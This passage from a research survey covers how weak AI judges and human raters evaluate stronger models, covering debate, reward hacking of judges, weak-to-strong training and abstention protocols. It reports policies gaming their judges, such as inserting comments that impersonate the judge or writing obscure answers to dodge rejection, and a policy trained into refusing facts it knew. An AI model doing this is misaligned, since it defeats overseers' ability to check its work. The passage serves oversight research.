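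How much people defer to an AI assistant depends on how much of its output they see. Jain and colleagues gave some raters help from an AI fact-checker on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. Raters who saw only its search results and the evidence it had selected were 79.3% accurate on sentences where its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. Where its verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, not significantly different from the 61.5% of raters without help. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts scored up to 86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Experimenters can measure harmful deference by comparing people with and without help on the cases where the help is wrong.

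The fact-checker in this study could abstain, and people judged the sentences on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower. This raised accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people saw the evidence. Accuracy rose because people did better than the fact-checker on those sentences.

### Debate as help for a weak judge

Language models acting as judges can also receive help. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and in debate, a second model argues too, usually for the other side. Researchers first proposed debate as a way to train models, but the studies below used it only to help a judge assess an answer.

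In their 2024 study of weak judges, Kenton and colleagues compared consultancy and debate when Gemini 1.5 Pro chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong answers. In debate, where an opponent had to argue for the other answer, judges caught far more of its wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of its right ones. On tasks where the judge had all the information, these two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy would not have shown the improvement in error detection. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse on those tasks after a debate than when it answered alone.

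Debate can also make a judge accept far more wrong answers. Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5-mini write programs and argue about them in front of a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano. The judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the programs, 39% when each copy also defended its own, and 90% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two debaters are both wrong but confident, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

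*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results from a different format. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution, and another copy acts as a critic that may agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which averages its performance at identifying right and wrong solutions. Like balanced accuracy, it penalises a judge that accepts everything.

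| Task | Strong model | Judge | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
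| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat the proposer's defence in five of the eight rows. An abstention experiment needs to compare debate with a judge that sees only the solution. On that comparison, debate made a real difference in four rows. For gpt-oss in mathematics, debate only undid the harm from the proposer's one-sided defence. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

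The accompanying paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. The paper covers only five pairs of models, so these conditions are tentative.

The second condition may not hold even where debate helps. Elasky and colleagues compared the judges' recall, a measure of how many solutions they labelled correctly, according to whether the critic was right:

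| Critic | Judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though the prompt told them to verify the solution themselves. Debate had helped the first pair, so a judge can become more accurate by deferring to a good critic, just as a person can by deferring to a good model.

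None of these judges could abstain. An experiment that allows abstention should record the judge's verdict and confidence both before and after the judge reads the critique. A judge who starts out unsure but becomes certain after reading any critique will stop abstaining, even when the critique is wrong.

### Help that changes with the policy

In these debate studies, the strong model usually supplied both the answer and the criticism. In Bowman's study and Recchia's first experiment, people questioned the same model whose answers they were evaluating. If an experimenter used either arrangement to evaluate a series of increasingly capable policies, the evaluator's help would change with each policy. In a debate, for example, the small judge would stay the same while its critic grew stronger.

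A fall in abstention would then be hard to interpret. The stronger critic might be explaining the policy's mistakes better, or it might be persuading the judge to accept them. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were slightly more accurate on average when the debaters were stronger, so a stronger critic can help the judge more. But a critic built from the policy is also likely to miss the policy's own mistakes.

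The experimenter can separate these effects by running the judge alone, with the same critic for every policy, and with a critic built from each policy. The error detection rates below are invented.

| | Weakest policy | Strongest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 25% |
| Judge with the same critic throughout | 70% | 40% |
| Judge with a critic built from the policy | 65% | 68% |

The evaluator is fixed only in the first two rows, because a judge and an unchanging critic together form a constant system. Its abstention rate should rise in both. In the third row, the evaluator changes with each policy and might reasonably abstain at a steady rate. An experimenter who ran only that version would not see the judge's own loss of ability in the results.

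Human evaluators are harder to keep constant than models. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy between the first and last rounds, and at least one of Recchia's freelancers had somebody else do the work. As the raters improved, the evidence that had helped them earlier stopped making a significant difference, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. If participants judged the weakest policy first and the strongest last, practice could hide a decline in their ability to assess the answers. Mixing the policies in random order, without naming them, spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the policies.

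## When the policy is trained on the evaluator's verdicts

In grid and sandwiching experiments, the policy has no information about how the judge will mark its answers. Developers also use judges to train policies, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The policy attempts many problems, the judge scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This reinforces any answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Researchers call exploiting such mistakes reward hacking.

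The same judge can help training on problems the policy often solves and harm it on problems the policy rarely solves. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On a problem that the policy solves in half its attempts, 82% of the accepted answers are right, so training mostly reinforces right answers. On a problem that it solves once in 100 attempts, only 4% of the accepted answers are right, so training mostly reinforces wrong ones. If those wrong answers share a feature, such as a confident tone, the policy can learn to use it on every problem.

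A judge may abstain sensibly on answers from untrained policies and still fail during training. Mistakes that it accepts with high confidence may be rare at first, but they receive the most reward, so they become more common.

### A fixed judge that gets worse

Kenton and colleagues measured this effect in their study of debate training. They trained the policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on problems like those in the AIME contest, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour. They used the answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where it replaced the judge.

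They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. The MCC depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, but only slightly over the range in this study. A judge that always accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.61 whether the policy is right 65% or 75% of the time.

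When the judge worked alone, its MCC fell steadily during training, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
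|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The two-point difference between the first two rows is based on three training runs without debate and four with it. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers contained these comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. An evaluator with fixed weights and instructions can therefore check less because the answers it reads have changed, so an abstention experiment should record the length of the judge's reasoning.

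Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to exploit this judge sooner. A critique helped less than it had with the normal judge, but adding a rebuttal from the policy brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a critique. When they trained the policy on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on many problems.

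The judge could not abstain in the main experiments, but an experimenter could treat it as abstaining whenever fewer than seven of its eight votes agree. Training would undermine this rule, because an answer gets the full reward only when all eight votes favour it. As the average reward approaches 1, the votes become unanimous and the abstentions disappear, whether or not the answers are right.

### Acceptance without improvement

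In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The judge read each solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct, and the reward came from the probability of "Yes". The table shows the six pairs with Qwen2.5 judges, tested on 200 new problems.

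| Judge | Policy | Accuracy before training | After 150 steps | Answers accepted before training | After 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% | 99% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairs, although acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. To test whether the judges caused this, Wang repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may only mean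 that the training was too short. Short training does not explain its fall to 9% under the weakest judge, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% when the answer key supplied the rewards.

The policies' accuracy during training was misleading. Under the 3B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on training problems rose from 24% to 39%, but Wang found no detectable gain when taking only the policy's most likely answer. The policy's answers during training included some random variation, and they had become more concentrated on the answer that was already most likely.

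Many of the mistakes the judge accepted were ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this answer at 0.82, on a scale that Wang had calibrated on answers from before training. A judge that abstained below 0.8 would therefore have accepted it.

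Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when one model, Qwen3-4B, both wrote and judged answers to GSM8K problems. Training raised the acceptance rate from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning at length. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap can be larger when the policy makes more mistakes. When the same model reasoned before answering, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

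Zhou also tested an instruction that resembles an abstention rule. The prompt told the judge to work out the answer independently and to reject the policy's answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The policy's answer was visible both times. This suggests that reading a plausible answer had influenced the judge's own working, so it was often not uncertain enough to reject. A judge that commits to an answer first could abstain when it is unsure of that answer, but this depends on its ability to solve the problem. On programming problems, committing first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse.

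### The capability gap or the judge's own quality

Researchers disagree about what determines how badly a policy exploits its judge. Some think it is the capability gap between the two, so a policy far ahead of its judge should exploit it sooner and more thoroughly. Others think it depends on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the policy's strength.

Most experiments cannot separate these explanations. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and kept the same policy, the judge became less accurate and the gap widened, so both explanations predict the faster exploitation they found. Strengthening the policy while keeping the same judge widens the gap but also changes the kinds of mistakes the judge sees. In a crossed design, several policies each train against several judges, so the experimenter can compare pairs with similar gaps but different judges.

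Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, which is an AUROC for how the judge ranks the policy's right and wrong answers, not its own verdicts. The gap is

gap = ln(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)),

where accuracy is the policy's accuracy before training. A larger value means that the judge is further ahead, which should protect it if the gap account is right.

To measure the damage, Wang set a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, then calculated

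fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) ÷ (1 − share accepted at the start).

Wang chose two comparisons before running the experiments that would complete them:

| Comparison | Judge | Policy | Gap | Steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3B | 0.5B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 7B | 1.5B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
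| B | 1.5B | 0.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 3B | 1.5B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy failed sooner and more completely, contrary to what the gap account predicts. The better judge lasted longer even though its policy was stronger.

The results for all 12 pairs are less clear. The final fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Only the correlation with AUC clearly differs from zero, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the data do not establish that AUC is the better predictor.

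A large part of the problem is that there are only two policies. The gap is a function of the judge's AUC minus a constant for each policy, so within each policy (seven judges for the smaller, five for the larger), ranking the judges by gap gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. So only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the accounts. The pairs also share judges, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

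The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies, the case the gap account mainly concerns. The only judge smaller than its policy came from a different model family and solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. It was fooled almost completely, but a Qwen2.5 judge the same size as the policy was too, so the comparison could not reveal any effect of a gap.

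Zhou's results add some evidence against a simple version of the gap account. With time to reason, the judge model could solve 93% of the problems, compared with the 20% the policy got right, yet it accepted most of the policy's mistakes. A judge's ability to solve problems offers little protection against such errors if the judge does not use it when judging. A large capability gap in the judge's favor is therefore no reason for an abstention experiment to skip testing the judge on policies trained against it.

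### Learning from a weak supervisor's labels

An evaluator can also train a policy by supplying labels, as the small supervisor does for the larger student in the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy of the student trained on weak labels − accuracy of the supervisor) ÷ (accuracy of the student trained on true labels − accuracy of the supervisor).

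If the supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same student trained on true labels scores 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4, and typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when they changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor. They usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer. Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse during the first pass through the data, because they began to learn the supervisor's errors. This resembles the rise and fall that Kenton and colleagues found, although these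 students never received rewards from a judge.

PGR figures are comparable only if they use the same starting point. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, measured from the performance of the policy trained without debate. If the starting point is instead the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, as in Burns's formula, the policy trained without debate recovered 56% of the gap and the policy trained with debate recovered 76%.

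Burns and colleagues tried training the student on only the 5% to 20% of labels in which its supervisor was most confident, which should help if that confidence is informative. It helped when about 60% of all the labels were correct but no longer helped when 70% to 80% were, even though the supervisor was typically well calibrated.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, filtered labels with a probe of the supervisor's internal activations instead. The probe learned from labelled questions, usually from a different data set in the same format, and then scored the supervisor's answers to new questions. Each method of selection kept the same number of labels. The table gives the test accuracy of the largest Qwen3 student in each domain:

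| | General knowledge | Contest mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 18.9% | 0% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 26.0% | 38.1% |
| Trained on the supervisor's most confident labels | 85.7% | 25.6% | 37.5% |
| Trained on the labels the probe trusted most | 87.1% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Trained on true labels | 87.0% | 27.4% | 39.9% |

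For these students, choosing labels by the supervisor's confidence was slightly worse than choosing at random, although it sometimes helped smaller students. The probe did better, nearly matching true labels in two domains and beating them in chess. Salem and colleagues had poor results with a linear probe, but this probe's success suggests that a supervisor's activations may contain more information about its errors than its stated or measured confidence does. The probe worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

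A strict limit on errors leaves few labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a threshold that would keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, and only 16.1% of the labels passed it.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the student decide when to ignore its supervisor. They trained the student, Qwen-14B, to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. If it predicted this with a probability above 0.8, it trained on its own answer. Otherwise it used the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The supervisor was Qwen-1.8B. The full method recovered much more of the gap than ordinary training on weak labels, but it also used true labels for a separate set of science questions. Another version trained on those extra labels without using them to select anything:

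| Training | PGR on SciQ | PGR on BoolQ | PGR on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Weak labels and the extra true labels | 64% | 33% | 30% |
| Full method with selection | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The extra labels account for at least about two-thirds of the improvement on SciQ and BoolQ, and about a third on CosmosQA. The student's predictions of what it knew were also unreliable on harder material. After training on science questions, they had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, another science test, but 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than chance.

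### Filtering and the supervisor's confidence

A filter that drops doubtful labels is a form of abstention, but a student's accuracy only indirectly measures how well the supervisor abstains, because the filter changes which questions the student learns from as well as how many labels are right. For example, the probe in *Trust Functions* tended to select easier chess puzzles. To check whether this explained the benefit, Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected labels at random while keeping the same mix of difficulty. The difficulty mix accounted for most of the gain for a student with 1.7 billion parameters but none of it for the two largest students.

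Filtering can also fail when the supervisor's confidence is good. Burns and colleagues discarded at least 80% of the labels, and losing so many examples may have outweighed the gain in quality. A more direct test compares the error rates of the kept and dropped labels. The labels that the probe kept were 98% correct in general knowledge and 95% correct in chess, but only 69% correct on the mathematics problems the student trained on.

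None of these studies can show whether abstention rises with the policy's capability. The supervisor answers each question without seeing the student's work, so its confidence is the same whether the student has 1 billion parameters or 14 billion, and its abstention rate would be too. Lang and colleagues' method drops labels based on the student's confidence instead, so the supervisor never abstains.

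Training on labels can still affect later abstention experiments, because developers may use the student as the next judge. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a student which closely imitates its supervisor ends up with a similar calibration error. For questions with two possible answers, their result implies

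|ECE of the student − ECE of the supervisor| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)),

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a measure of how much they differ. If D is 0.01, the two calibration errors can differ by at most 10 percentage points. An overconfident supervisor therefore tends to produce an overconfident successor, unless the student learns to disagree with it.

### Rewards for answers on which the judge abstains

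If a judge can abstain during reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide what reward to give for answers on which it abstains. The policy's answers affect when the judge abstains, so any choice of reward gives the policy an incentive to cause or avoid abstentions. When labels are instead filtered before training, the student has no way to influence which ones are dropped.

Wang used a common method called GRPO. The policy answers the same problem several times, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a hard problem. The judge accepts two, rejects four and abstains on two, one of which is right. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected answer earns 0. The table shows how far each reward is from the average of the eight.

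| Treatment of the abstained answers | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Fixed reward of 0.6, the average over all problems | +0.60 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| Average reward of the judged answers to this problem | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Exclusion from training | +0.67 | −0.33 | No effect |
| True label from a stronger evaluator | +0.63 | −0.38 | +0.63 if right, −0.38 if wrong |

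In general, a policy gains by making the judge abstain if the reward for an abstention exceeds the chance that the judge would otherwise accept the answer. The same arithmetic applies to policies that can decline to answer. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, *TIAR* (2026) calculates that a policy should abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) controls how often a model gives up partway through an answer by setting a fixed reward for doing so.

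Giving abstentions zero reward makes them as bad for the policy as rejections, so the policy learns to avoid them. It can do this by explaining its work more clearly, which is desirable, but also by sounding more certain or avoiding correct approaches that are hard for the judge to follow. The judge's abstention rate will then fall as training continues, and an operator may take this as a sign that the judge can still evaluate the policy's work.

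In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show how much harm it can do to give no reward for answers the judge doubts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and gave "I don't know" a reward of 0.5. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated the probability that each answer was right. At the strictest setting, an answer earned 1 if this probability was above about 0.98 and nothing otherwise. The answer "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic scored 0.96, so it earned nothing.

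The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the policy answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, none of which had appeared in training. It still knew most of them, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know". To confirm that the rejections caused the refusals, they trained the policy on verdicts copied from another judge, changing only those on the twelve answers. The policy refused 31% of the capitals when none of the twelve was rejected and 97% when all were.

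The overall figures did not show the problem. Policies trained on the judges' verdicts refused 25.5 questions per 100 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often. The judges' verdicts changed which questions the policies refused but not how many. A more lenient judge avoided this problem but accepted so many wrong answers that its policy never learned to say "I don't know".

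A fixed reward of 0.5 for answers the judge abstained on would have made them worth as much as "I don't know", removing the policy's incentive to refuse. But on hard problems, a fixed reward can encourage the policy to write long or obscure answers that the judge cannot assess. In the table, an abstention worth 0.6 is better than average because the judge rejects most of the answers it marks. Part of the rise in the judge's abstention rate on hard problems would therefore come from the policy learning to write such answers. On an easy problem where the judge accepts 90% of answers, the same reward would be below average, and the policy would learn to write clearly.

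Giving abstained answers the average reward for their problem removes this bonus. This has nearly the same effect as excluding them, since an answer with exactly the average reward makes no difference to training. However, under both treatments, a wrong answer that the judge would have rejected goes unpenalized if the judge abstains, so the policy still gains from making such answers obscure. With exclusion, the policy also learns nothing from a problem if the judge abstains on every answer to it. As more problems become too hard for the judge, training would concentrate on those it can still assess.

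True labels remove the reward for obscure wrong answers and give full credit for right answers that the judge cannot follow, but they are expensive and require an evaluator that can still assess the policy. Even with true labels, the policy learns to make mistakes that the judge confidently accepts, because these earn full reward, while wrong answers that make the judge abstain go to the stronger evaluator and earn nothing.

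Random checks of accepted answers can reduce this incentive, but rare checks need heavy penalties. If the stronger evaluator checks 5% of accepted answers, a wrong answer that the judge always accepts still earns full reward 95% of the time. Its average reward falls to zero only if the penalty for each detected mistake is 19 times the reward for an accepted answer. If the stronger evaluator checked half of the accepted answers, a penalty equal to the reward would be enough.

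There is little evidence on how these treatments compare. In some preliminary debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, which is similar to letting the judge abstain, and the results were no better than those of training without debate. To compare the treatments directly, researchers could train copies of one policy under each treatment, then measure the copies' accuracy and the judge's abstentions on new problems.

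Once abstentions affect the reward, their frequency is no longer an independent warning. An experimenter can track the abstentions of a second judge kept out of training, but that judge may share the first one's weaknesses. In Zhou's experiment, training against Qwen3-4B also raised the share of wrong answers accepted by Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%, and by Llama-3.1-8B from 48% to 57%. A policy trained with an answer key provides a better comparison. If the two policies are equally accurate, but the judge abstains more often on wrong answers from the policy trained with the key, the difference is probably due to what the policy trained on the judge's verdicts learned about the judge.

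## A complete protocol and how to read its curves

No published study appears to have run the full experiment with a fixed judge and a series of policies. The closest is *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026). They had four judges mark factual answers from two policies, Qwen3-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. For each combination of judge, policy and question set, they chose a confidence threshold that kept errors to at most 20% of the verdicts given. The table shows the share of answers each judge could mark without a web search, first for Qwen3-8B and then for Llama-3.1-70B.

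| Judge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% → 67% | 1% → 7% | 4% → 5% | 0% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 82% | 7% → 22% | 3% → 8% | 5% → 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% → 84% | 14% → 12% | 15% → 15% | 35% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 48% | 22% → 2% | 21% → 12% | 40% → 2% |

The two smaller Qwen judges abstained less on the stronger policy, and the Llama judge abstained much more. Badshah and colleagues write that coverage drops for all judges with the stronger policy, but even when the judges could search the web, Qwen3-4B marked more of the stronger policy's answers than the weaker policy's on three of the four question sets. Whether the judge and policy come from the same model family might explain part of the pattern, because a judge that shares a policy's mistakes needs a stricter threshold to stay within the limit, but two policies from different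 families are too few to tell. Badshah and colleagues also reset the thresholds for each policy, so the results do not show whether a judge would have abstained more under a fixed threshold.

In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) did keep thresholds fixed, but changed the task instead of the policy. Small classifiers predicted whether a model's reasoning had led to a right answer, using signals such as the model's token probabilities. Balaji set the classifiers' thresholds on school mathematics and applied them to other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new task was above that limit, and in none of the other 27. Typically, the thresholds made the accepted answers only slightly less error-prone than the full set.

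### The protocol in order

1. **Write the plan.** The experimenter records the main comparison, the decision rule and the grounds for excluding data before collecting any verdicts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang stored a hash of each stage's plan, a digital fingerprint that would reveal later edits, and listed every departure from it. One of Wang's cut-offs turned out to lie just above the level at which the best judge's failures levelled off, which made it a poor measure for that judge. A small pilot can catch such problems before the plan is final.

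2. **Choose the questions and at least five policies.** Contest mathematics with an audited key is a good start. The policies might range from 50% to 95% right. With only two or three, one unusual policy could produce the whole result. It is easiest to begin with the strongest policy and find 200 questions that it sometimes gets wrong, since the weaker ones will usually fail on them too. The right answers can come from another 200 questions, which every policy sometimes gets right. A further set of questions is for calibration only.

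3. **Freeze two or more judges.** They should come from different families and should not be among the policies. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to medical questions about images, without saying which of six models had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

4. **Set the threshold on the weakest policy.** About 500 labelled answers, half right and half wrong, are a reasonable minimum. In Balaji's simulations of a model with a 16% error rate and a limit of 12%, a method with an AUROC of 0.76 could usually find a threshold with 200 labelled problems, but needed about 500 to accept half the answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 were too few for that. The starting abstention rate should also leave room for movement. A judge that already abstains on 80% of the weakest policy's wrong answers can add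 at most 20 points.

5. **Collect forced verdicts.** Each judge marks every answer as right or wrong and gives its confidence. Applying the threshold to this confidence produces the first abstention curve.

6. **Collect explicit abstentions in a separate pass.** The same judges mark the same answers again with "cannot tell" as a third reply and no other change to the prompt. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle images and text, used this arrangement. Some judges then declined more than half of the samples with one kind of flaw, but their scores remained unreliable where they did not abstain. The plan should specify which of the two abstention curves decides the result.

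7. **Score the verdicts against the hidden labels.** For each judge and policy, the experimenter calculates the measures described earlier, separately for right and wrong answers.

8. **Repeat the analysis with reset thresholds.** This uses the stored verdicts, but needs 500 calibration labels for every policy. The experimenter should also report how often random resamples of the calibration data yield any usable threshold. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure found a threshold in only 0.5% of draws, and 52% of those thresholds broke the error limit. The statistical guarantee still held, because it counts the draws with no threshold as successes.

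With 200 right and 200 wrong answers from each of five policies, two judges and two passes, the experiment needs 8,000 verdicts. Finding the wrong answers takes far more work than producing these verdicts.

### Sample sizes and intervals

With 200 wrong answers, an error detection rate near 0.5 has a 95% interval of about ±0.07:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.069.

A policy that is right 95% of the time has to produce about 4,000 answers to yield 200 wrong ones. If the other four policies are right 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of the time, they need about 4,000 between them.

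The formula assumes that the 200 answers are independent, which is reasonable if each comes from a different question. Suppose they come from 50 questions, with four wrong answers to each, and the judge's results on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, so the 200 answers carry as much information as 80 independent ones and the interval widens to ±0.11. Collecting more answers to the same few questions is therefore a poor way to reach the target.

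Resampling by question deals with this automatically. The computer draws questions at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set. For each draw, it takes every policy's answers to that question and every judge's verdicts on them. It recalculates the results, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Fiedler resampled the calibration questions separately from the test questions. An abstention experiment should do the same and choose the threshold again in each round, so that the interval also reflects chance variation in the calibration set.

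Resampling and the simple formula can both fail for small groups. If a judge catches all 30 errors in a group, both give a zero-width interval at 100%. The Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends for small data sets, runs from 89% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also advises against resampling (bootstrap) intervals for samples under 100.

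Because the policies answer the same questions, the experimenter can pair their results and subtract one from the other on each question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. The difference between two independent detection rates near 0.5 has an interval of about ±0.10. If the two policies' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces this to ±0.07. The smallest true difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting would then fall from 14 points to 10.

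Testing several judges makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by testing the p-values in order, from smallest to largest. With three judges, it compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 3, the next with 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first that fails. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, all three pass. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every value with 0.05 ÷ 3, so only the first would pass. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's correction to every comparison, including those the researcher might not have planned to report.

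Agreement between judges should not count as replication, because judges share many mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language-model judges predicted the outcomes of product tests. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

### How many labels a judge can save

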